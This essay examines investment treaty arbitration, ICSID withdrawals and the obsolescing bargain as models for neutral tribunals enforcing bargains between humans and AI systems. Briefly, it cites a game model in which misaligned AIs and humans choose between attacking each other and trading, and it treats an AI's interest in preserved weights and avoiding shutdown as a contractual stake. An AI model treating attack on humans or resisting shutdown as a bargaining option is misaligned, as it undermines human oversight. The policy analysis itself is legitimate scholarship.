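# Investment treaty arbitration and the New York Convention as models for neutral human–AI tribunals

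## Promises made by the party that controls the courts

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor bring a claim against the host state, the state where it invested, before a panel of private arbitrators instead of that state's own judges. The right to do so usually comes from an investment treaty, in which states promise certain treatment to each other's investors, and sometimes from a contract or a domestic law. Two conventions help a winning investor collect abroad: the ICSID Convention of 1965, which covers only disputes between states and foreign investors, and the New York Convention of 1958, which covers foreign arbitral awards in general. Some writers on advanced AI propose that people and companies make binding bargains with AI systems. These bargains raise a difficulty similar to that of a state's promises to investors, because humans would write the law and staff the courts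 that enforce them.

### A mine and a tax promise

Suppose a company builds a mine because the government has promised to hold its taxes steady for 30 years. The company spends its money on shafts, roads and a processing plant, none of which it can take out of the country. From then on, the government can collect more by raising the tax than by keeping its promise. If the company sues there, the judges apply whatever law the same state has passed.

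Something similar happened in Mali, where the Canadian company Barrick ran the Loulo-Gounkoto gold complex under conventions (long-term mining contracts) with the state. In 2023 Mali adopted a new mining code to increase its share of mining income, and Barrick at first refused to accept it, according to Africanews' *Canadian firm Barrick settles gold mining dispute with Mali* (2025). Clowes reported in *Barrick's next risk in Mali is loss of key gold-mining permit* that Barrick went to arbitration and asked for a declaration that its conventions were "not subject to any legislative or regulatory changes under Malian law". Mali replied that the Loulo convention, which fixed a stable tax regime for a set period, had expired in April 2023. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether Mali's promise was still in force.

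In June 2025, while that case was pending, the Bamako Commercial Tribunal, a Malian state court, transferred operational control of the mine from Barrick's subsidiaries to an outside administrator at the government's request, Mining Technology reported. The parties settled in November. According to Afronomicslaw's *Barrick Mining Corporation v. Republic of Mali*, Barrick agreed to pay about $430 million and withdraw its arbitration claims, and Mali agreed to drop all charges, secure the release of four detained employees, end the administration and return three tonnes of seized gold worth roughly $400 million. Barrick regained control of the mine in December, and the arbitrators never ruled on the dispute over the tax promise.

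### The obsolescing bargain

The standard model of this pattern is the obsolescing bargain, which Raymond Vernon developed in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out its steps. At first the company has more bargaining power, because it can build elsewhere and has skills the host state lacks, so the state offers good terms. Once the company has invested, it cannot easily move its assets, which gives the state power over it. The state also needs the company less as local firms learn the trade. If a mine, for example, turns out far more profitable than expected and the profits flow abroad, the original terms look worse to the state every year. The state then demands more, which can mean anything from higher taxes to outright expropriation.

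A hypothetical mine costs 100 to build and brings in 200 over its life, after running costs. The state promises to take 60 of that in tax. If it breaks its promise, it takes 130.

| Outcome | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| No mine | 0 | 0 |
| Mine built, promise kept | 40 | 60 |
| Mine built, promise broken, no remedy | −30 | 130 |
| Mine built, promise broken, state pays 70 in compensation and 10 in legal costs | 40 | 50 |

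Once the mine is built, the state gets 130 if it breaks its promise and only 60 if it keeps it. The company keeps digging even if the state breaks the promise, because 70 in revenue after tax is better than nothing. But a company that expects this will not build the mine, and the state will get 0 instead of 60. The state therefore has a reason to want a promise it cannot break. Guzmán, in *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, similarly explains that investment treaties are popular because they let a developing country bind itself, which gives it an edge over its rivals for the same capital. Guzmán also argues that developing countries as a group may lose, because they compete with one another and give up part of the benefit.

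The last row of the table assumes that the company always wins and the state always pays. Let *p* be the chance that the company actually ends up with its money. Breaking the promise is then worth 130 − 80*p* to the state, which is more than 60 unless *p* is above 7/8. The company will build whenever −30 + 70*p* is positive, so at anything above 3/7. Between those two values the mine goes up and the state breaks its word anyway. Arbitration in that range insures the investor without deterring the state. (The sum leaves out the state's reputation with the next investor, which could matter more than the award.)

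It is unclear how often bargains obsolesce. Eden and colleagues, who defend a broader version of the model, report that most scholars of international business had given up on the original because case studies kept finding companies that held on to their terms. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none. Foreign car makers in Mexico gained bargaining power after they arrived, since local suppliers came to depend on them and the government wanted their next round of technology.

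The model still fits mining best. *TRQ and Rio Tinto* (Cote, Estrin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Oyu Tolgoi copper mine in Mongolia, which operates under a 2009 investment agreement. The mine's operating company, Oyu Tolgoi, and the government sent their tax disputes to the London Court of International Arbitration in 2020. The case was still under way in 2026, when the company filed a complaint about another tax assessment.

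### How an arbitration runs

Arbitration requires the consent of both sides. Two companies usually give it in a clause of their contract, while a host state usually gives it in advance, in a treaty. IISD (2026), a research institute on sustainable development, describes the state's consent as a standing offer to all qualifying foreign investors, which an investor accepts by filing a claim. The investor rarely has to try the local courts first.

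Each side then normally appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides together or a neutral authority choose a third, who presides. The three read arguments and documents, hear witnesses and decide by majority. Their decision, called the award, is binding and usually orders one side to pay money.

Outside the ICSID system, every arbitration has a seat, the country whose law governs the proceedings and whose courts may cancel ("set aside") the award. The hearing can take place elsewhere, so arbitrators with their seat in Paris can hold it in Singapore. An investor that distrusts the host state's government has a strong reason to want a seat in another country, because a seat in the host state would let the courts the investor wanted to avoid cancel the award.

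Arbitrators cannot enforce their own awards. If the loser does not pay, the winner takes the award to courts in countries where the loser has assets. The winner asks first for recognition, which means that the court accepts the award as binding, and then for execution, which means the seizure or sale of those assets. The New York Convention obliges courts in its member countries to enforce a foreign award unless one of a short list of grounds for refusal applies.

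The ICSID Convention created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank body that administers these cases. The convention goes further by barring national courts from setting aside ICSID awards, which only an ICSID committee can annul. Every member state must enforce the sum awarded as if it were a final judgment of its own courts, though state immunity still prevents creditors from seizing much of a government's property.

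### AI systems under present law

An AI system cannot use investment treaty arbitration or the New York Convention in its own name. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter, so they have no legal rights or duties. When a self-driving car or a chatbot does harm, courts look for a person to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer or the user. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that an AI system is its maker's property and cannot make an enforceable contract. Anyone who makes a deal with it can refuse to perform without penalty. If the other side does perform, the owner can take the proceeds, and may also delete the system for trying to make the deal.

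Several American states have since written the exclusion into statute. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for artificial intelligence, as well as for land, bodies of water and atmospheric gases. Idaho and North Dakota had enacted exclusions earlier. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* finds such bills in twelve states since 2022 and counts Tennessee as the fourth state to pass one, though *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced another in September.

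The demand for contracts may grow regardless. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become "consumers of law". In one of Kolt's examples, an agent buys market data for a start-up and never receives it. The agent would have a use for a court, but today the claim would have to belong to the start-up, or to another person or company that holds it as a proxy.

### The goods game

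Salib and Goldstein want to change this for the sake of human safety. They would give capable AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, whether or not the systems are conscious. Their argument starts from a model of conflict between humans and AI systems whose goals differ from ours. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Attacking is the better move whatever the other side does, so both attack. A contract promising peace would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to sue in.

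Small trades are different because a court can enforce them. Salib and Goldstein model such a trade as a "goods game", in which the seller values the goods at 1, and the buyer values them at 6 and could pay 3. The table gives the buyer's payoff first.

| Outcome | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer refuses to pay, seller delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
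| Buyer pays, seller refuses to deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, refusing gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does, and both get 1. With a contract, a party that defaults owes damages, usually the agreed price, plus some litigation costs. Performing then gives the higher payoff, and both get 3. If the parties repeat the trade, after 1,667 rounds each has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would have brought (the model ignores discounting). Mutual attack remains a possible equilibrium, so continued trade still depends on each side expecting the other to keep trading.

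The second column depends entirely on what Salib and Goldstein call "the neutral third party of the legal system". That fairly describes a decent court in a dispute between two human traders, but the players in the larger model are "humans" and "AIs", and the humans control the court. If the AI system delivers first and the court upholds its claim with probability *q*, refusing to pay is worth 5 − 3*q* to the buyer and paying is worth 3, so the buyer pays only if *q* is above two-thirds. If *q* is below one-half, the AI system does better to keep the goods, so a court can prevent the trade without always ruling against the AI system.

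Salib and Goldstein have a partial answer. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign corporations and of immigrants who cannot vote, and few governments tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the gains from dealing with them would vanish too. There is something in this, but foreign companies are an awkward example. They are the very group for whom states signed thousands of treaties with a separate forum, because investors did not trust the ordinary courts of the host state to protect them. Salib and Goldstein also remark that each trader is better off opting into a jurisdiction that enforces contracts vigorously. An arbitration clause is a way of opting in. (They concede that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts, and arbitration does not remove that problem.)

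### Developer breach and state interference

A proposal for a neutral forum has to specify whose breaches the forum would address. One danger is that a private developer breaks a promise to an AI system, such as a promise of computing time in return for a piece of research, or a promise to preserve the system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). This is an ordinary contract dispute except that the claimant is an AI system. The New York Convention is the closer model here, since states designed it mainly for commercial disputes.

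The other danger is interference by a state. A legislature might void contracts with AI systems or tax away the proceeds, or an agency might seize the data center. States built the investment regime mainly to guard against such conduct. An ICSID tribunal can hear a foreign investor's claim against a state, but it has no power over a developer that defaults. The New York Convention does not stop a legislature from changing the law, but it helps investors enforce awards that non-ICSID tribunals make against states.

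A state could also take away the AI party's ability to bring a claim. Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons whom the law recognizes, such as human beings, from persons whom the law creates, such as corporations, and note that a state can revoke the status it has created. Salib and Goldstein use corporations as their precedent. AI legal personality modeled on corporations would be another promise made by the party that controls the courts.

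Both dangers are worse when the party that controls the courts also holds the other side's property or people. Mali held the mine, the gold and four employees during the arbitration, and a developer or government that controls the hardware would hold the AI party itself. The example of the Mexican car makers suggests some protection, because a system that still has valuable work to deliver gives its counterparty a reason to keep the bargain. A system that has already delivered its work in return for a later payment lacks that protection, as did the company with the finished mine.

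The two dangers can also occur together. Suppose a government orders a developer to shut down an AI system to which the developer owes computing time. The developer will cite the order as its excuse, and courts in many legal systems will accept it. The state is then the only party worth suing, but it never promised the AI system anything.

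## How investment disputes moved from diplomacy to arbitration

Before the 1960s, an investor whose property a foreign government had taken could sue in that government's courts or ask its own government for help. Suing in the investor's home courts was little use, because many countries gave foreign states complete immunity from suit and, as *Domestic courts in investor-state arbitration* (Prislan, 2019) explains, states kept few assets abroad for a creditor to seize.

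### Diplomatic protection

An investor's home state, the state of the investor's nationality, could help through a legal mechanism called diplomatic protection. The investor first had to try every remedy available from the host state's courts and agencies. If that failed, the home state could take up ("espouse") the claim and press it by negotiation or before an international tribunal. The claim then legally belonged to the home state. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1924 that a state which takes up its national's case "is in reality asserting its own rights".

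The investor therefore had no say in how the claim was handled. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that the home state alone decides whether to grant protection, how much to grant and when to stop, and that it may decide for political reasons unrelated to the case. A government that needed the host state as an ally could decline to pursue the claim and leave the investor with nothing.

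Governments sent many of these claims to temporary tribunals or joint claims commissions, a practice that Prislan traces to the Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States. The commissions were slow, and some never finished their work. Host states did not always agree to them freely. Polanco Lazo writes in *The No of Tokyo Revisited* (2014) that powerful states sometimes offered arbitration as the only alternative to force.

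### The blockade of Venezuela

In December 1902 British and German warships captured most of Venezuela's small navy and, together with Italy, blockaded its ports. The three governments wanted payment of defaulted loans and compensation for damage to their nationals' property in Venezuela's civil wars. In February 1903 Venezuela agreed to submit most of the claims to mixed commissions and to set aside 30 percent of the customs revenue of its two main ports. Other countries also had claims but had not sent ships. A tribunal in The Hague ruled in 1904 that the blockading powers had a right to be paid first, so their use of force had gained them priority over the other claimants.

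"Gunboat diplomacy" of this kind was less common than people often assume. Polanco Lazo cites Michael Tomz, who studied government bonds between 1820 and 1913 and found that creditor governments generally neither used nor threatened force on behalf of bondholders. But Latin American states had experienced enough armed intervention to want a rule against it.

In 1868 the Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo proposed that foreigners should have no greater rights than citizens and must take their disputes to the local courts, a position known as the Calvo doctrine. He also pointed out that European governments did not invade one another to collect private debts. Latin American states later wrote "Calvo clauses" into their contracts, in which the investor gave up the right to ask its home state for protection. The United States objected to the clauses, and it was doubtful that an investor could sign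 away diplomatic protection, because that right belonged to the home state. In 1910 Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, gave the American answer to the doctrine, arguing that equal treatment with citizens was enough only if the country's legal system met a general standard of justice. In practice, the countries exporting the capital judged who met that standard.

During the blockade, Luis María Drago, Argentina's foreign minister, made the narrower argument that no state should use force to collect another state's public debt, because lenders had weighed the risk of default when they set their terms. A Hague convention of 1907 adopted a weaker rule, under which member states agreed not to use force to recover contract debts unless the debtor state refused arbitration or failed to comply with the award.

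By mid-century the United States relied on economic pressure instead. *Legalization, Diplomacy, and Development* (Gertz, Jandhyala and Poulsen, 2018) recounts how Congress shut out Cuban sugar after Cuba expropriated American property, although State Department officials had warned that keeping Cuba away from the Soviet bloc mattered more than rescuing the investments. In 1962, after an expropriation in Brazil, Congress passed the Hickenlooper amendment over the Kennedy administration's objections. It required the government to cut off aid to any country that expropriated American capital. Presidents mostly avoided invoking the amendment, but they cut aid and threatened sanctions in order to avoid it, and the companies nearly always received fair value.

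Diplomatic protection therefore worked rather well for large American companies in those years. But it burdened host states, and also American diplomats, who had to use influence on a company's dispute that they would have preferred to use on the Cold War.

### A convention on procedure

Several drafts had tried to settle how states must treat foreign-owned property. The German banker Hermann Abs and the British lawyer Hartley Shawcross published one in 1959, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, produced another in 1962. Neither became a treaty because governments could not agree on the rules, especially on how much compensation a state owed when it expropriated property.

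Aron Broches, the World Bank's general counsel, left those rules out. In 1961 he began consulting the Bank's executive directors about a facility that could settle disputes under whatever rules applied. The Bank had a practical reason to be interested, since states and investors kept asking its president to mediate. In *The Role of ICSID in International Economic Law*, Kinnear (2023), then ICSID's secretary-general, calls the choice of procedure over substance "especially sage" because states have since preferred to negotiate their obligations individually. The choice also let states join without conceding anything about what they owed investors.

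Legal experts from 86 countries discussed a first draft at meetings in Addis Ababa, Santiago, Geneva and Bangkok between December 1963 and May 1964, according to the World Bank's *Report of the Executive Directors on the Convention* (1965). The Bank's governors met in Tokyo in September 1964 to decide whether to go ahead.

A note to the World Bank's *I.B.R.D. Resolution on Settlement of Investment Disputes* (1964) records that the governors adopted the resolution without a formal vote, and that those of 19 Latin American countries and the Philippines asked to go on record as opposed. *When 21 Countries Opposed World Bank Plans for an Investor-State Dispute Institution*, an essay from the Latin American news agency ALAI, also lists Iraq as opposed. Writers often describe the episode, which became known as the "No of Tokyo", as a vote.

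Félix Ruiz of Chile, speaking for the Latin American states, argued that their constitutions already gave foreign investors the same protection as nationals. He said the new system would let a foreigner sue a state outside its own territory, a privilege that citizens did not have. Calvo had taken the same position a century earlier. The objection is serious because, if a government breaks the same tax promise to a foreign mining company and a local one, only the foreign company gets a neutral tribunal.

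The Bank went ahead without them. A committee with members from 61 countries advised on the text that winter, and the executive directors approved it in March 1965. The convention came into force in October 1966, after 20 states had ratified it.

### The ICSID bargain

Five articles of ICSID's *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes* contain most of the bargain. Article 25, which opens the second chapter, *Jurisdiction of the Centre*, allows ICSID to take a legal dispute that arises directly out of an investment, between a member state and a national of another member state, if both sides have consented in writing. Neither side can then withdraw its consent alone. The convention's preamble states that membership does not amount to consent, so a state can belong for decades without agreeing to arbitrate anything. The drafters did not define "investment" because they thought the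 need for consent protected states well enough. They had in mind consent in a contract or an investment law, but roughly three-quarters of ICSID cases have rested on consent in a treaty.

Under Article 26 of the ICSID Convention, consent to ICSID arbitration rules out every other remedy unless the parties agree otherwise. A state may still require investors to go through its own courts first, but only if it makes this a condition of its consent. This reversed the old default, under which the investor had to finish with the local courts before its government could bring a claim.

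Article 27 bars the home state from giving diplomatic protection or bringing an international claim over a dispute once its national and the host state have consented to arbitrate it under the convention. Calvo clauses could not reliably achieve this because they had the investor give up a right that belonged to the home state, whereas under Article 27 the home state gives up the right itself. It may still hold informal talks aimed only at a settlement, and it recovers its full rights if the host state does not comply with the award. The Hague convention of 1907 was similar in that the creditor's government held back only while the debtor accepted arbitration and obeyed the result.

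ICSID awards are final because Article 53, reproduced in UNCTAD's *Binding Force and Enforcement*, allows no appeal or other remedy outside the convention. Article 54 requires other members to enforce an award, but only its "pecuniary obligations", as ICSID's *Recognition and Enforcement* puts it. If a tribunal ordered a state to return a mine, Article 53 would oblige the state to obey, but Article 54 would not oblige courts elsewhere to enforce the order.

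| Party | Gave up | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Its home state's protection during the case, other courts, any appeal on the merits | A claim under its own control and an award enforceable in every member state |
| Host state | Control of the forum, the power to withdraw consent once both sides had given it | Relief from claims by the home state, perhaps more investment |
| Home state | The right to espouse the claim | A reason to refuse investors who wanted it to intervene |

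The World Bank described this as a careful balance between investors and host states, and noted that states could file claims too. States rarely do so. Schultz and Dupont, in *Dynamics of change in international investment law*, list states' position as "perpetual respondents" among the long-standing academic criticisms of the system.

### Whether arbitration took the politics out

Broches hoped that the convention would "insulate such disputes from the realm of politics and diplomacy". Lawyers call this depoliticization, and it became a standard argument for investment treaties as well. For a weak state, a treaty that brings in no extra capital may still be worth signing if it keeps a great power's ambassador from pressing the president on an investor's behalf.

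Paparinskis (2010), in *The Limits of Depoliticisation in Contemporary Investor-State Arbitration*, doubts that "depoliticisation" means much. The drafters judged whether a dispute was political by who brought the claim, so they replaced the home state with the investor and changed nothing else about the dispute. A dispute over a water tariff or a mining tax is just as sensitive when a company brings it. The home state may also own or control the investor, and so still take part in the dispute through it. Paparinskis follows the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht in treating every dispute under international law as political.

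That criticism leaves open the factual question of whether home states intervene less when their investors can arbitrate. Gertz and colleagues tested this for the United States using the State Department cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. They found 219 disputes from 1996 to 2010 between American investors and the governments of 73 developing countries. They counted an intervention as serious if American officials linked the dispute to aid, trade or other benefits, discussed it with the head of state, or raised it on an official visit.

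| | Disputes | Serious US intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No US investment treaty | 135 | 30% |
| US investment treaty in force | 84 | 29% |

The result held when they controlled for the host economy's size, growth and investment climate and for the type of dispute. American officials were more likely to intervene if the investor had already gone to the local courts or if the dispute concerned a contract, but a treaty made no detectable difference. The estimates rule out a reduction of more than about 7 percentage points in the rate of intervention. Gertz and colleagues call an effect of that size negligible. That is a little strong, because a 7-point drop from a rate of 30 percent would eliminate nearly a quarter of the interventions.

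The case of Occidental Petroleum in Ecuador shows how diplomacy and arbitration can work together. In August 2004 Ecuador was threatening to cancel the company's oil contract, and Occidental asked the American embassy for help. By the end of the next day the ambassador had raised the matter with the president and four ministers. Ecuador cancelled the contract in May 2006, and the United States suspended trade negotiations a day later. Occidental also took the case to ICSID under the investment treaty and won $1.8 billion, which an annulment committee later cut to about $1 billion. American officials had known since 2004 that the company would probably bring a claim, but they intervened anyway.

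The study has limits. The leaked cables are perhaps 5 percent of the total, and they cover one unusually powerful home state. Some investors in the no-treaty group could probably arbitrate under a contract or another country's treaty, which would make the two groups less distinct. Gertz and colleagues also compared disputes by whether a treaty existed, not by whether the investor had filed a claim. An investor covered by a treaty usually consents to arbitration by filing, and Article 27 does not restrain the home state until then. So the study is weak evidence of how home states behave once an ICSID case has begun. It does show that the availability of arbitration did not stop American diplomats from intervening.

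Defenders of investor-state arbitration compare it with the blockade of Venezuela. Stephen Schwebel, a former president of the International Court of Justice, called it a "significant and successful substitute for the gunboat diplomacy of the past". Roberto Echandi, a former treaty negotiator for Costa Rica, argued that international law is one of the few tools that small countries with little economic or military power have. The cables partly support this view, because American officials explicitly linked a dispute to trade or other benefits in only 7 of the 219 cases, and never to aid. But threats were rare with or without a treaty, and Gertz and colleagues attribute the change to American policy after the Cold War. The United Nations Charter had also restricted the use of force two decades before ICSID opened. Comparing countries cannot show what American diplomacy would look like if investor-state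 arbitration had never existed.

Mohanty and Bakos (2023), in *The Depoliticization of Investment Disputes*, offer a more modest defense. They argue that the convention largely removed both governments' political influence from the proceedings, but that the underlying dispute remained political because it concerned a government's decisions. They also approve of letting the home state intervene again if an award goes unpaid, since investors would otherwise lose faith in arbitration and return to political pressure. This version of the thesis seems the most defensible, because an investor no longer needs its government's permission to bring a claim, and its government cannot give up the claim in exchange for something else, such as an air base.

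Some of the conflict also moved into the host state's domestic politics, a risk that Schultz and Dupont argue the system's designers neglected. As tribunals ordered very large payments and constrained public policy, voters who had never heard of investment treaties began to want a say in them.

### Why states agreed

The World Bank's directors said the convention's "primary purpose" was to increase the flow of private investment, though they conceded that attractive countries would receive capital whether or not they joined. The early members included several newly independent African states seeking foreign capital. By June 1966 the Central African Republic, Gabon, Ivory Coast, Tunisia and Congo (Brazzaville) had ratified, according to the World Bank's *Settlement of Investment Disputes* (1966). Nearly all of Latin America except Brazil accepted investor-state arbitration in the 1990s, when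 governments there were competing for investment. Research on whether they got much more of it is mixed, according to Gertz and colleagues.

Host states also knew that an investor without a tribunal could still ask its home government, such as the United States or Britain, to intervene, so refusing arbitration did not guarantee that the dispute would stay in their own courts. Home states had reason to agree too, because they were tired of pressing their companies' claims. A government deciding whether to give AI parties a tribunal might want their work as much as host states wanted capital, but no foreign government would intervene on their behalf, because an AI system has no home state.

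## Obtaining consent to arbitrate that the state cannot withdraw

States usually consent to arbitration years before any dispute arises, and a later government may regret it. The consent's value to an investor depends on where the state gave it and how easily the state can withdraw it.

### Contract, statute and treaty

A state can consent in a contract with one investor, in a domestic investment law or in a treaty.

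| Source | Who can use it | How the investor consents | How the state can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The company that signed | By signing | Only with the company's agreement |
| Domestic investment law | Any investor the law covers | In writing, or by filing a claim | By repealing the law before the investor accepts |
| Investment treaty | Any qualifying investor from the other state | In writing, or by filing a claim | By ending the treaty, usually after a long delay |

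A state's consent to arbitrate is firmest when it is given in a contract, but the investor needs enough bargaining power to get one. Consent given in a domestic law is the weakest, because the legislature can repeal the law. An investor can reduce that risk by sending a letter accepting the law's offer to arbitrate while the law is still in force.

For its first two decades, ICSID heard only cases based on contracts or domestic laws. In January 1987, Sri Lankan security forces destroyed a shrimp farm during an operation against Tamil rebels. Asian Agricultural Products Ltd, a Hong Kong company with a stake in the farm, had no arbitration agreement with Sri Lanka. It relied on a 1980 treaty in which Britain and Sri Lanka each agreed to ICSID arbitration with the other's investors. The treaty also covered Hong Kong. In 1990 a majority of the tribunal found that Sri Lanka had not taken adequate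 precautions and ordered it to pay $460,000 plus interest. This was the first ICSID award based on consent in a treaty.

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and lawyers call the relationship between them "privity". AAPL had no privity with Sri Lanka. Paulsson (1995) gave this kind of case its name in *Arbitration without Privity*, and warned that a "staggering variety" of claims might fit the arbitration clause of the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments. A state that makes a standing offer cannot know who will accept it or over what dispute, and the investor may not even exist when the offer is made.

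An open offer to arbitrate would suit AI parties, since a government could make it to systems that nobody has built yet. A statute would be the simplest way to make the offer, but also the easiest to undo. A treaty would be harder to undo, but it would need a second state willing to sign for the benefit of AI systems.

The table breaks down ICSID's cases by source of consent. The all-time figures come from ICSID (2026), and the yearly figures come from IISD's *Record ICSID Caseload and Trends in FY2025* and HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026).

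| Source of consent | All cases, 1972–2025 | New cases, year to June 2025 | New cases, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral investment treaties | 58% | 45% | 62% |
| Other treaties | 20% | 27% | 24% |
| Contracts | 15% | 21% | 8% |
| Domestic investment laws | 7% | 7% | 6% |

The fall in contract cases amounts to only about nine cases, since ICSID registered just 67 new cases in the first of those years and 60 in the second.

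### What keeps consent in place

An arbitration clause would give an investor little protection if the state could cancel it along with the rest of the contract. Arbitration law therefore treats the clause as a separate agreement, a doctrine called separability. If the state cancels a mining contract, the clause survives and the arbitrators decide whether the state was entitled to cancel. Libya nationalized the oil concessions of Texaco and another American company in 1973 and 1974 and refused to take part in the arbitration. The sole arbitrator held that the clause had survived and went ahead without Libya.

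Article 25(1) of the ICSID Convention bars a state from unilaterally withdrawing its consent to arbitrate once both sides have consented. A company with an ICSID clause in its contract has this protection from the day it signs. A company that relies on a treaty has only the state's offer to arbitrate until it accepts, and Article 25(1) does not stop the state from withdrawing that offer.

Most treaties slow that withdrawal by requiring notice, and some allow it only at fixed intervals. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *What Remains of Venezuela's Bilateral Investment Treaty Network* (2026), Venezuela can end its treaty with Britain on one year's notice, but its treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg renews for ten years at a time. Most treaties also contain a survival clause (or "sunset clause"), which protects existing investments after the treaty ends, typically for 10 to 20 years.

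Suppose a company invests in a mine in March 2020 in return for a 30-year tax promise. The treaty requires one year's notice of termination and has a 15-year survival clause. It offers arbitration at ICSID or, failing that, under the UNCITRAL rules, United Nations procedures that parties can use without a permanent institution. On June 1, 2026, a new government gives notice that it is ending the treaty and leaving ICSID.

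| Date | Event | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2020 | Company invests | It can accept the treaty's offer, including ICSID |
| June 1, 2026 | State gives both notices | ICSID consent is safe if the company has already accepted |
| December 1, 2026 | ICSID exit takes effect | The company can no longer accept ICSID arbitration, but the UNCITRAL rules remain open |
| June 1, 2027 | Treaty ends | The survival clause protects the mine, but not investments made after this date |
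| June 1, 2042 | Survival period ends | The treaty no longer covers new breaches |
| March 1, 2050 | Tax promise ends | |

The treaty therefore leaves nearly the last eight years of the tax promise unprotected, when the mine is old and the company has little bargaining power left.

It is also unclear what happens if the company accepts between June and December 2026. Article 72 of the ICSID Convention, reprinted in Britain's *Arbitration (International Investment Disputes) Act 1966*, preserves obligations arising from consent that the withdrawing state, its subdivisions or agencies, or its nationals gave before the notice arrived. Akin Gump's *Colombia's ICSID Threat* (2026) describes how tribunals disagreed about this after Venezuela left. In *Fábrica de Vidrios Los Andes*, the tribunal required both sides to have consented before the notice. The *Venoklim* and *Blue Bank* tribunals let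 investors accept during the six months before withdrawal took effect, reasoning that the delay would otherwise serve no purpose. Akin Gump advises investors to accept before the notice if the treaty allows it, but to do so they have to guess when a government will leave.

### Leaving ICSID and coming back

The ICSID Convention's drafters expected withdrawals mainly from states that objected to an amendment. But Aron Broches told them that a state could leave at any time without giving a reason (Schreuer, Malintoppi and colleagues, 2010, *Article 71*). Four Latin American states have withdrawn.

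| State | Notice | Exit took effect | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | May 2007 | November 2007 | Outside |
| Ecuador | July 2009 | January 2010 | Rejoined in 2021 |
| Venezuela | January 2012 | July 2012 | Outside as of June 2026 |
| Honduras | February 2024 | August 2024 | Rejoined in August 2026 |

According to Akin Gump, by the end of 2023 investors had brought 16 publicly known cases against Bolivia, 15 against Ecuador and 24 against Venezuela since each state left the ICSID Convention. Claims could continue because the investment treaties were separate agreements, and many offered another forum. Even when a state also ended a treaty, a survival clause often kept existing investments covered. Venezuela ended its treaty with the Netherlands in 2008, but a 15-year clause protected existing Dutch investments until 2023.

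When a state withdraws from ICSID, investors lose some protection, because courts can refuse to enforce a non-ICSID award on the grounds listed in the New York Convention. Akin Gump understates this loss when it concludes that withdrawal changes the forum but not the state's exposure to claims.

Honduras left the ICSID Convention while facing a $10.8 billion claim from Próspera, the developer of a semi-autonomous charter city, over the repeal of the law that had allowed such cities. Próspera had filed in 2022, before Honduras gave notice of withdrawal, so leaving could not end the case. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that President Nasry Asfura signed the convention again in March 2026, promising investors "legal security". Indigenous and human rights groups objected that the arbitration system puts foreign capital ahead of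 collective rights. Honduras ratified the convention in July, and it took effect there on August 16, according to ICSID (2026).

Other states have only partly returned to international arbitration. Ecuador rejoined ICSID in 2021, but its voters rejected wider acceptance of international arbitration in a 2024 referendum. Bolivia's government sent its legislature an investment bill in August 2026 that included international arbitration, but critics pointed out that the constitution prohibits it. By late October the government was drafting a replacement, according to El Día's *Gobierno redacta un nuevo proyecto de Ley de Inversiones* (2026). Venezuela passed a hydrocarbons law in January 2026 that allows arbitration, without rejoining ICSID.

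All four governments were seeking new investment when they moved back toward arbitration, which fits the obsolescing bargain. A state gains from escaping its promises when it has little new capital to attract, but it gains from renewing them when it needs another mine or oil field. Investors have to consider that the next government may withdraw again.

### The Energy Charter Treaty and the EU court

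Rich countries have withdrawn as well. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016. France, Germany and Poland followed in 2023, and Britain and the European Union in 2025, largely because the treaty let fossil fuel companies challenge climate policy. The treaty's survival clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a withdrawal, so an investor from outside the EU that invested there before the EU left can bring claims until 2045. The British oil company Rockhopper filed its case against Italy in 2017, a year after Italy left.

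Survival clauses eventually expire. Freshfields' *Navigating Investor-State Dispute Trends* (2026) suggests that ICSID's figures may already reflect the end of protection under treaties that South Africa and India terminated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further and held that some offers to arbitrate had been incompatible with EU law all along. Achmea, a Dutch insurer, had won an award of about €22 million against Slovakia under a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia. In *Achmea* (2018) the court held that the treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law because the arbitrators might have to interpret that law, on which the court must have the final word. Unlike a national court, an arbitral tribunal cannot refer such questions to the Court of Justice, and the courts that review its awards do so on only a few grounds.

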